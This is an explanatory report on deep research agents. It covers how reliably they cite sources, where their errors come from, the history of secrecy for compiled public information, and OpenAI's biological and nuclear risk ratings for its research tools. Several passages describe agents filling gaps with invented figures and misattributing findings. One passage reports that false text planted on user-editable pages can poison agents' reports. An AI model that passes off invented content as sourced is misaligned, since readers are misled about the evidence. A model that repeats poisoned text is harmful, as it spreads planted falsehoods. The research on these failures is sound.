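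*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well sources supported the claims in agents' reports on 100 questions. An AI judge, adjusted to match human experts' ratings, compared each claim with its source. The source fully supported the claim in 71% of cases for OpenAI's agent, 69% for Qwen's, 56% for Perplexity's and 55% for Google's. OpenAI's reports contained about 109 pairs of claim and source on average, so roughly 32 claims in each report had only partial support or none.

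Improvement in citations since then is hard to measure because each test uses different questions and standards. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. It also describes DRACO, a 2026 test built from 100 real requests to Perplexity, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Together, these results give no sign of a leap like the one on BrowseComp.

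Agents may cite less accurately when they read more. *Cited but Not Verified* found that deeper searches lowered factual accuracy, while the links stayed just as valid and relevant. This is consistent with models recalling details less reliably as their context fills up. An agent with notes on 100 papers may recall a finding correctly but attribute it to the wrong paper.

### How the errors arise

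Some errors come from papers that the agent could not read in full. If an article is behind a paywall, the agent may see only the abstract, which usually gives the main result but leaves out many of the conditions. Websites also block automated visitors. In four sets of search tasks studied by Yu and colleagues, such blocks stopped an agent built on MiroThinker-30B, an open model, at 1,127 of 19,574 steps, or about 6%. Readers can't notice these gaps unless the agent's report lists what it could not open.

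Other errors come from shallow reading. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 100 BrowseComp questions, it relied too heavily on search snippets in 20 cases and stopped too early in 20. On another set of 100 search questions, it stopped too early in 75. These results come from a small model from 2025, and stronger models search for longer. Azime and colleagues found a subtler form of shallow reading, in which agents mostly drew on surveys and summaries instead of the original papers. Such second-hand accounts can leave out the conditions of an experiment, as can an agent's own notes.

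Agents also rely on weak sources. Both agents in the African languages study cited Facebook and Reddit alongside academic papers. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents retrieve the same few user-editable pages for many common questions, so false text planted there can reach their reports. A report may also cite several pages that look independent but all repeat one forum post.

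The remaining faults appear when the agent writes the report. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for these faults in 100 runs of each of two research agents. A single run could have more than one.

| Fault | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a conflict between sources or relied too much on one | 10 | 23 |
| Filled gaps with unsupported content | 25 | 80 |
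| Drifted away from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The two agents failed in very different ways, so a user who is used to one agent's failures may be unprepared for another's. GPT-5 judged reports from an agent that ran on GPT-5, so the judging may have favoured that agent.

Filling gaps is the hardest of these faults to spot, because the invented part looks like the rest. It often happens when the requested format needs information the agent did not find. If the boatbuilder asks for a table of corrosion rates for ten alloys and the notes cover seven, the model may supply the last three from memory or make them up. Jung and colleagues found that an agent had reported treatment effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved.

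### What an expert notices and a novice misses

Experts already have a rough idea of the answer when they read a report, so a marine engineer would notice a corrosion rate ten times too high, or a missing well-known study, without opening any links. In early 2025, specialists in signs of general disease that appear in the eye asked four research tools to review their field. They report in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* that the tools were inconsistent about including landmark papers, so they gave the tools a list of essential ones, which a newcomer could not have written.

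Good prose hides the problem from non-experts. *Deep Research Agents: Major Breakthrough or Incremental Progress for Medical AI?* reports that non-expert readers could hardly distinguish the OpenAI agent's review in that experiment from one written by a person. Structure and fluency normally suggest that a writer knows the subject, but an agent can produce both without understanding the evidence.

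A novice can check that a linked page exists and concerns marine alloys, but agents usually pass these easy checks. Noticing that the experiment used fresh water, or that the quoted figure applies to a different heat treatment, takes more knowledge. Omissions are even harder to notice because the agent's report contains no sentence to check.

Checking all 109 claim-source pairs in an average OpenAI report from 2025 would also take about nine hours, at five minutes each. An expert can save most of that time by checking only the claims that look surprising or matter most, but a novice does not know which those are. Kong and colleagues see the same problem throughout AI-assisted research, where systems can often produce plausible work faster than they can show that it is correct.

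Novices can catch some errors by running the same question through two agents and investigating the differences, or by asking for the exact passage behind each important claim. These checks catch invented sources and careless citations fairly well, but they fail when both agents rely on the same weak page or miss the same paper. A practical attempt can also expose a mistake, though it may not show which of the agent's claims was wrong. In trials with untrained people, AI errors have misled participants.

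## Why was gathering the literature thought to be a barrier to misuse?

Compiling a scattered technical literature used to take trained people months or years, and few of those who wanted to cause serious harm seemed likely to manage it. The assumption has four steps:

1. The knowledge is public, but it is scattered across many papers, theses, patents and manuals.
2. Gathering it takes time, access to the sources and training in the field.
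3. Most people who want to cause serious harm lack at least one of these.
4. The scattering therefore protects the public, although nobody planned it.

Deep research agents weaken the second step of the argument. The third step is the hardest to check because nobody can survey the people it describes, and it was never true of governments or of experts with bad intentions. Judges, secrecy officials and an information scientist each examined part of the argument decades before these agents existed.

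### Public records that were hard to find

The legal version of the idea comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS news correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for its file on a businessman's arrests and convictions. They wanted only matters of public record, which anyone could in principle look up in court files. An appeals court had held that a person has very little privacy interest in such facts.

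The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and the records that someone might find "after a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". Government lawyers called the protection that comes from scattered records "practical obscurity". The Court pointed out that the federal government had spent money collecting and indexing the records, which would have made little sense if the facts had been freely available. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to summaries of criminal histories, even though the individual events were on public record. It concluded that a compilation can affect privacy more than "the combined power of the bits of information contained within". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), the ruling was unanimous, although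 two justices objected to applying it to every such file.

Practical obscurity lasts only as long as searching is hard. Judge Hornby told a conference of federal judges that court records lose their obscurity once people can easily search them remotely, according to Nextgov's *Online court records under review* (2000). The courts were considering leaving some details out of online copies, sealing more paper files, or giving judges and lawyers fuller access than the public. Ardia's *Privacy and Court Records* later described the obscurity of court files as rapidly disappearing.

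All these remedies need someone who controls the files, but nobody controls the scientific literature, because thousands of journals, universities and patent offices publish it separately. The company that runs an agent can still restore some obscurity by limiting what the agent will gather. OpenAI trained its deep research model to refuse requests for details such as a private person's home address, even if the address was online. On 55 manually written test requests, the launched model followed the company's privacy rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the version without safeguards.

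### Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Officials who protect military secrets have long disagreed about whether facts that are harmless separately can become secret when someone puts them together. Quist, in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1992, argued that they cannot unless the person compiling them adds something of substance. A short sum expresses part of the argument. Let *d*(*x*) be the damage from releasing fact *x*. An unclassified fact does no damage by definition, so for *n* such facts

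*d*(*x*₁) + *d*(*x*₂) + … + *d*(*x*ₙ) = 0.

This settles the matter only if the damage from a whole collection equals the total damage from its parts. An American appeals court took the opposite view in 1978. In a passage that Quist quotes, the court compared foreign intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces.

Quist argued that if a combination of facts reveals a secret, officials made a mistake earlier by not classifying at least one of them. Similarly, someone who cuts up a secret photograph must withhold a key piece to stop others from reassembling it. This rule requires officials to foresee every useful combination, so Quist told them to assume that each reader is highly qualified and knows everything already published on the subject. Few readers came close to that standard in 1992. An agent may bring more of them closer to it, and officials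 cannot take back facts that are already public.

Quist describes a 1982 case that shows how much the protection of information can depend on the effort needed to gather it. A newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of any single unit were unclassified. A trial court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could each ask about one unit. The Army replied that it would notice such requests early and refuse them, and a higher court sided with the Army. Gathering the facts piece by piece was possible in principle, but it was slow and conspicuous. Someone who collects facts from public web pages does not have to ask the people who want to protect them.

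Governments also keep some scientific data secret simply to make an adversary spend resources on finding it again. Manhattan Project officials deciding what to declassify used 15 person-years of work as a guideline for a substantial effort. Quist accepted this reason for secrecy when the work needs scientific expertise, but not when it is clerical. For example, a table of road distances copied from public maps should stay public however long it took to make. A technical handbook is different because an expert has chosen which values to trust, and the same applies to a review article that judges the evidence. Deep research agents do the clerical work cheaply. They also attempt the expert work, but do it much less reliably.

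American rules have since allowed officials to classify some compilations. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) permitted this if the combined facts reveal a damaging association or relationship that the separate facts do not. *Classification by association or compilation*, a rule on nuclear information in the Code of Federal Regulations, went further and accepted "completeness or comprehensiveness" as a possible reason. But Obama's order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a report that a private person compiles from scientific journals.

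### Knowledge that nobody had put together

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that published papers can jointly contain a discovery that nobody has made, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes a case in which one group of papers shows that *A* affects *B*, and another shows that *B* affects *C*. Anyone who reads both groups could infer that *A* might affect *C*. If neither group cites the other, and no later paper cites them together, nobody may have noticed the connection.

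In Swanson's first example, *A* was dietary fish oil and *C* was Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Papers on fish oil showed that one of its fatty acids can make blood less viscous (thick). Papers on Raynaud's disease reported that some patients had unusually viscous blood. Blood viscosity was *B*, the link that suggested fish oil might help these patients.

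*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's disease. A logical argument connected the two groups, although no citations linked them. In 1988, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients. They concluded that it might help patients tolerate cold and delay the narrowing of their blood vessels, as Swanson reported in an information science journal.

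The example shows why adding up the value or damage of separate facts is a weak method. The two groups of articles contained a possible treatment only when combined. The same is true of the boatbuilder's separate findings about hot welding and a heat-sensitive alloy, which matter in combination. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, describes other ways a literature can hold unnoticed knowledge. A paper in one field may refute a theory in another, or many weak pieces of evidence may together make a strong case.

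The number of possible links grows much faster than the literature. With *n* specialities, there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to compare, so 1,000 specialities make 499,500 pairs. Most pairs have nothing useful in common, and a researcher has to find the few that do. Swanson and Smalheiser built software to help, which took the titles of articles on two subjects and listed the words that appeared in both, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then had to decide which shared words pointed to a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that this required "a high level of subject expertise", and they had described only seven examples in ten years.

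Computers later took over more of this work. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered the fish oil connection semi-automatically. Their task was easier than Swanson's because they already knew which connection to look for. Such a link is also only a hypothesis. Fish oil might have failed in patients for reasons no paper mentioned, and it took a trial to find out. Someone who combines hazardous findings from different fields would face the same uncertainty.

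### Three physicists and a public library

The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s gives a rare measure of how much work it once took to use the open literature. The name refers to the unknown number of countries that might one day build nuclear weapons. Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design one without access to secrets. It gave the task to physicists with recent doctorates and allowed them only unclassified sources.

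According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory expected the work to take one year. Three physicists working part-time took about three years, from 1964 to 1967, for a total of three person-years. A veteran weapons designer at the laboratory told them that their design would have worked.

The result supports the idea that gathering and using public knowledge takes time and training. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they could use the laboratory's computers and its unclassified reports. It also helped that they knew such a weapon was possible. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the laboratory's James Frank suggested not. But the result also shows that scattered literature does not stop a capable team willing to spend the time. The three person-years included calculation and design as well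 as reading, so the literature review alone took less.

The US government treated the finished design as secret from the moment the physicists created it, although all their sources were public. Decades later, reviewers preparing the records for release still removed the list of publications the team had used. Anyone could have read those publications, but the list would have spared a reader the work of finding which ones mattered. An agent's bibliography can save the same kind of work if the agent has chosen well.

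### What it costs people to review a literature

Systematic reviews in medicine give more recent figures. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, a 2025 study of reviews of animal experiments, found that teams expected to need a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months to submit their work to a journal. *A decade of systematic reviews* reports that reviews at one American medical school took an average of 295 days to reach submission and 642 days to reach publication.

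The labour is expensive too. *Toward Automated Data Extraction According to Tabular Data Structure* puts the cost of a single review at up to $141,000. Lau (2019), in *Systematic review automation thematic series*, puts the cost of a large US government review, with five main questions and about 10,000 search results to assess, at more than $300,000. One unusually broad health review, described in *Modular literature review*, took 9,360 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

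These figures are only a rough guide to the barrier against misuse. Medical reviewers have to search thoroughly, document every step and satisfy a journal, while someone who wants one workable method could stop much sooner. But the reviewers were trained, and a novice might never have produced a usable result. The work was also getting faster before deep research agents appeared. In *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools*, Clark, Glasziou and colleagues (2020) used older software to finish a job that normally takes about a year.

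### Which parts of the work agents cut

A literature review has four kinds of cost, and agents reduce some much more than others.

| Part of the work | What it involves | What agents cut | What agents leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searching, obtaining papers and discarding irrelevant ones | Most of the hours | Papers they miss or cannot open |
| Understanding | Following technical language and extracting results | Much of the reading and explaining | Checking the explanation against the source |
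| Selecting | Deciding which findings to trust | Some of the comparison | Most of the expert judgment |
| Combining | Fitting the findings into one answer | The drafting and some of the links | Checking whether the answer is right |

Finding the literature is the easiest part to measure. *It takes longer than you think* reports that medical librarians spent a median of 18.5 hours on their part of a review, mostly on designing searches. The researchers then have to go through the results. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* gives slow and fast hourly rates for this work: 120 to 308 abstracts screened, 15 to 30 full papers obtained, and 12 to 24 full papers checked for relevance.

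Suppose a search returns 10,000 results, as in Lau's example, and 500 look promising enough to open. At the slow rates, one person would need 83 hours to go through the abstracts, 33 to obtain the papers and 42 to check them, or 158 hours in total. At the fast rates, the total would be 70 hours. Finding the papers would therefore take about two to four weeks of full-time work, even in a large review. Extracting the data typically takes another fifth of the time a team spends on review and analysis. Much of the remaining work is planning, judging the evidence, combining it and writing.

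An agent can cut the weeks of searching to minutes, though it misses many papers. It can also explain an unfamiliar term or method as often as the reader asks, which probably helps a novice more than an expert. But most of the agents' errors in the Cochrane tests arose in selecting and combining the literature. An expert can correct these errors and still save weeks, but a novice often can't correct them.

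### The case that information was never the main obstacle

Some experts reject the assumption itself, arguing that people who wanted to build such weapons mainly lacked materials, facilities and practical skill.

The Nth Country Experiment also supports this view. The physicists produced a design on paper, and their report estimated that a plant to make the material for the weapon would cost about $60 million at 1960s prices and need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of the necessary skill was also tacit. Frank, who edited the report, doubted that even stolen blueprints would be enough, because "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

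Biology requires less industrial equipment, but the work still takes skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that without help from advanced AI, about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, compared with about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 0.1% of everyone else. These are one researcher's very uncertain judgments, but if they are even roughly right, reading is a small part of the problem for most people. Righetti counted planning an attack without being caught as a separate barrier.

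This view is compatible with the idea that scattering protects. A person who wants to cause harm needs knowledge, materials and skill, so the chance of success is roughly a product:

*P* = *k* × *m* × *s*.

Here *k* is the chance of gathering the right knowledge, *m* is the chance of then getting the materials and facilities, and *s* is the chance of having the skill to use them. A hypothetical beginner with *k* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.05 has a 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, chance of success. If an agent raises *k* to 0.8, the chance becomes 4 in 1,000. People who fear agents can correctly say that the risk has quadrupled, and sceptics can correctly say that 996 of every 1,000 such beginners would still fail.

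For someone who already works in a laboratory but knows little about the hazardous subject (*m* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5), the same improvement in *k* raises the chance of success from 8% to 32%. Scattered literature therefore probably gave the most protection against capable people from neighbouring fields, who lacked only the right papers. It mattered much less for complete beginners, who had other obstacles.

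The formula treats skill as something a report cannot change, which may be wrong. Righetti considered future AI systems that could coach people through laboratory work and help them find their mistakes. Such a system would raise *s* as well as *k*. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may be advice that nobody had written down in one place. Only trials that compare people working with and without AI can show how much.

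## How did developers judge the danger of their own research tools?

Developers released their research agents without waiting for such trials, so they had to judge the danger from written tests and expert opinion. In February 2025 OpenAI formally rated deep research a Medium risk for chemical and biological threats, meaning it could help experts but not yet novices. In July it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. Other companies published much less about their research tools, and some published nothing.

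### What Medium and High meant in February 2025

The ratings came from OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. It set four risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
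| Medium | Make existing experts meaningfully better at creating a known threat | Users may learn critical facts faster, but experts already have the training |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat | Many more people could cause harm |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or do the whole job through connected equipment | Millions of people could die |

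Compiling literature falls almost exactly on the line between Low and Medium. OpenAI had a Medium level because a model might let people learn critical information faster than existing resources do, and a deep research agent is built to do that. The agent could therefore hardly have rated Low. The line between Medium and High depends mainly on who gets the help. That line also mattered commercially, because OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

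OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to revise them. According to the deep research system card, staff used "indicators" that linked test results to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then made a judgment, rather than letting test scores decide the rating automatically. The card does not give the biology scores that would have indicated High, so outsiders could not tell how close the agent had come.

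OpenAI rated deep research Medium risk in every category it tracked. In biology, it concluded that the agent could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also said that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create one. OpenAI expected a model to reach that point in the near future, and that model would be too dangerous to release on the same terms as deep research.

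### How the agent scored in biology

OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of deep research and the released version, both with and without web browsing. The human average for virology comes from OpenAI's later system card for ChatGPT agent, which used the same set of questions.

| Test | Deep research's score | Human score | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 62% helpful-only and 55% released, both with browsing | 40% average | Some, but no figure |
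| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | 28% with browsing and 27% without, both released | 42% median expert, 54% expert consensus | 1 point |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 68% and 72% | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% expert consensus | 4 points, according to the card |
| BioLP-Bench, 800 questions on 11 protocols | Above the experts | 38.4% | 2 points |
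| Hazardous biology knowledge, 1,520 multiple-choice questions | 90% with browsing | None given | 3 points |
| Sensitive long-form questions | Above 20% at every stage for the helpful-only version without browsing, 0% on the physical stages for the released version | None given | No figure |

The open-ended protocol questions are the most informative. Each described a common laboratory procedure that contained a serious mistake, reported the result and asked how to fix the procedure. Deep research scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but well below the median of 19 scientists, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

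By contrast, the agent beat an expert at the 80th percentile on tacit knowledge. The questions covered things known only to people who had tried a procedure themselves or who knew the right researchers to ask. But the questions were multiple choice, and it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Someone with a failed experiment has no list of answers to choose from, so the protocol score is probably a better guide to how much the agent could help a beginner. A written test can also cover only the tacit knowledge that its writers are able to put into words, and it can't show whether a person could do the work with their hands.

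The long-form questions came closest to asking for a compiled report on a dangerous subject. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous biological agents for national security clients. The questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. An AI model graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI compared the model's grades with a biosecurity expert's. The helpful-only version scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI concluded from this that its models seemed able to synthesise information relevant to biological risk.

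OpenAI also wrote that this test was "reaching a point of saturation", meaning that it would soon be so easy that it could not distinguish between better models. The card does not explain how a test can be nearly saturated when scores are reported only as above 20%, and without a human score for comparison, it is hard to judge how good 20% is.

The released version scored 0% because it refused the questions, some of which the helpful-only version could answer, so the score is evidence about its safety training. It scored 55% in virology and had the top score on the protocol questions, probably because those looked like ordinary requests for laboratory help. Refusing such requests would have made the product much less useful to biologists, but answering them made a good deal of dual-use help available to every paying user.

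### What browsing added

Where OpenAI gave a figure, browsing improved the biology scores by only 1 to 4 points. On the protocol test, 1 point is about one question out of 108. The figure for tacit knowledge is also uncertain. The card gives the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would mean that browsing made the agent worse, but then reports a 4-point improvement. The simplest explanation is that the card lists the two scores in the wrong order.

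Differences this small are hard to separate from chance. OpenAI's confidence intervals covered the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions, but not the luck involved in which questions the test happened to contain. The card warns that this can make results look more precise than they are. A rough estimate of the missing uncertainty is the standard error

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. With *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 108, the standard error is about 4.3 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have produced a score anywhere from 20% to 36%. Using the same questions with and without browsing removes some of this uncertainty, but a gain of 1 point is still very weak evidence of an effect. The 14-point gap between the agent and the median expert is more convincing.

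Web access did little for the agent, even though it was built to read the web, partly because most of the questions supplied the facts of a case and asked for a diagnosis, which takes reasoning more than reading. The tacit-knowledge questions covered things that are hard to find in print. In the test of hazardous knowledge, the released version already scored about 87% without web access, which left little room for improvement.

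These tests show that browsing added little when the agent answered exam questions. They are much less informative about the agent's main job, finding scattered papers and combining them, because most of them did not ask it to do that. The long-form questions might have measured this, but the card gives no scores for them with and without browsing. In February 2025, the developer of the best-known deep research agent had therefore tested the agent's knowledge of biology in detail but had only a rough idea of how much its research added.

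### The nuclear finding

OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions that could not be found online. The released agent scored about the same as most earlier models on the 222 questions about nuclear engineering. It had the highest score, 74%, on the 87 harder questions, which required expert or tacit knowledge.

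A score of 74% seems too high to show inability, and the card gives no human scores for comparison. The conclusion seems to depend more on physical obstacles, such as closely guarded material and equipment that is hard to hide. This argument is good for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological weapons, which can use other radioactive material.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in developing a weapon because it had used no classified information, and that a full evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also succeeded without classified information, and OpenAI's tests were too narrow to show whether an agent could have saved them much of the three years they spent.

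### Twenty-three days without a system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. The original announcement contained nothing about tests for dangerous abilities. A day later, OpenAI added a note that it had tested the underlying model and rated it Medium, and promised to publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card on 25 February, the day Plus users got the agent. Pro subscribers had by then been using it for 23 days.

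Mowshowitz (2025), in *We're in Deep Research*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it ran its safety tests before any release but believed it had to publish the results only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or outside programmers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this was the wrong distinction because anyone with $200 could buy access. He considered the release strongly against the spirit of the commitments AI companies had made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

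The announcement promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said it was unclear whether people had already tried to break the agent's safeguards, or whether OpenAI would withdraw the agent if a later test indicated High risk. Mowshowitz quotes him as accepting the value of gradual release but rejecting it as an excuse to skip disclosure for expensive products.

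OpenAI answered part of this in the card, writing that it had completed its tests for catastrophic risks before the launch and had then done more human and automated testing before widening access. The rating did not change. The delay mattered because nobody outside the company could examine the evidence for that rating while thousands of people may already have been using the product. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cited the late card as one of several signs that AI companies were falling behind on their promises.

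Mowshowitz also noticed a gap that publishing the card on time would not have fixed. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, and appeared not to have tested that model with deep research. He argued that safety tests for any new model should include deep research from then on. The argument is sound, because a rating for a model alone can go out of date as soon as the company puts that model in a better research harness.

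### How OpenAI redrew the line

Less than two months after the card, OpenAI rewrote the thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the Low and Medium levels because, it said, they had played no part in its decisions. A model now counted as High in biology and chemistry if it gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enabled them to create known threats. "Novice" meant anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the definition still concerned people with some scientific training. OpenAI removed new kinds of threat from the High level and left the most dangerous of them under Critical.

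"Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT. Fixing the year matters more than it may seem. Suppose *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the improvements that successive models bring to a novice's chance of success at some task. Compared with its predecessor, model number *k* adds only *gₖ*. Compared with 2021, its uplift is

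*U* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₖ*.

If each model adds 3 percentage points and the danger threshold is 12, the fourth model reaches the threshold even though none looks much worse than the one before it. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could therefore pass the threshold without noticing.

The new rules also separated ability from safeguards. Under the old framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk with its safeguards in place. Now it would first decide whether the model's abilities had reached the High level, and then whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI wrote that, until then, its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It was preparing to stop relying on this inability argument.

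The Medium level had been the only one that covered faster work by people who were already experts, the people most able to use a compiled report. After the level was removed in April, no level specifically covered a model that saved an expert months of reading but gave novices no meaningful help.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects for further research because it could not study them fully without classified information. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

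In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected coming models to reach High, while o3, the model family behind deep research, was still below it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected the first such model to be among o3's successors, according to Fortune (2025). The company was investing in laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless tasks, but it did not intend to wait for the results. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

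### Why ChatGPT agent counted as High

OpenAI published the system card for the successor, ChatGPT agent, on launch day, 17 July. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met that definition.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that the new agent was somewhat better. Each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but together they could bring a model to High. OpenAI therefore chose to treat the agent as if it had reached that level.

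The company's own biology tests show how small the latest step was:

- **Sensitive long-form questions:** ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at all five stages, and so did o3 with browsing.
- **Virology troubleshooting:** The helpful-only agent with browsing did no better than earlier models.
- **Protocol errors:** It had the highest score of any model tested, but was still below the median expert's 42%.
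- **Tacit knowledge:** It scored above 63% and below 80%, so it was still between the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus. Browsing helped somewhat.

The protocol test also shows that this evidence was unsteady. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, which would have put it just ahead of the median expert. It lowered that score after excluding more of the help the model had found online. The clearest sign of progress came from outside testers at SecureBio, who found that the agent did better than o3 mainly on tasks that required finding and analysing several sources.

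A critic could fairly object that this reasoning sets no threshold. If a model is on the cusp of a High rating and any improvement is enough to reach it, every later model will count as High whatever its test results. A precautionary rating also brings safeguards that sometimes block legitimate biologists.

The decision is easier to defend as a choice between two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent really is above the threshold, *L* the expected harm from releasing it without the extra safeguards if it is, and *C* the cost of adding them if it is not. Treating the agent as High is then the better choice when

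*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

OpenAI published no such calculation, but this one shows why a company might act without proof. If *L* is 100 times as large as *C*, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify acting. The conclusion depends on *L* and *C*, which nobody can measure well. Someone who thinks that materials and practical skill are the real barriers would put *L* much lower.

The April rules also made it easier for OpenAI to rate the agent cautiously. A High rating no longer depended on the safeguards, and it did not stop OpenAI from launching the agent that day, because the Safety Advisory Group had decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. These safeguards included training the model to refuse, automatically monitoring all the agent's traffic and banning users who sought dangerous help. A company without such measures ready would have had a strong reason to find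 its product below the threshold.

OpenAI's analysis of how someone might misuse the agent went beyond its own definition of High. It considered novices, but also the possibility that the agent would directly help experts create, modify and use known biological threats. Outside specialists had raised this concern, and the company prepared for it before launch. Including experts restored, in practice, much of what OpenAI had dropped when it removed the Medium level. The analysis also assumed that a dangerous user would need to question the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice.

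Because OpenAI rated each launch, it ended up offering two research tools with different ratings. After 17 July, customers could still choose the original deep research, rated below the High threshold, instead of the new agent, which OpenAI treated as above it. The tools' protections may have differed less than their ratings, since OpenAI had already added early versions of its new biological safeguards to o3 and other models.

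### What other developers published

OpenAI assessed its research agents as products, with the search tool switched on. Most of its competitors either assessed the underlying models instead or published nothing. Anthropic gave no risk rating when it announced its Research feature in April 2025, but its February system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its leading model, had included tests for biological danger. In May, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's decision in July was precautionary in the same way.

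Google launched Deep Research in December 2024 without publishing a risk rating for the tool. In April 2025 it upgraded the tool to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it had released in late March without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar commitments in 2024. A spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but would not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested it. Google published a model card later in April.

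Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies could not keep even these voluntary promises, they were releasing models too quickly. But the promises concerned new models, so a company could keep them all and still publish nothing about what happened when it connected an existing model to a powerful search tool.

Developers of open-weight models have to consider how others might modify them after release. In its model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI warned that a determined attacker could retrain them to remove their refusals or improve their harmful abilities. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous in biology as possible by retraining it, which included training it to browse the web. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did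 not reach the High capability level.

The table covers what each developer had published about severe misuse around the time of release.

| Developer and tool | Assessment published | Search on during tests for danger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research (February 2025) | Medium rating after one day, full card after 23 | Yes, and compared with search off |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Full card on launch day, treated as High | Yes |
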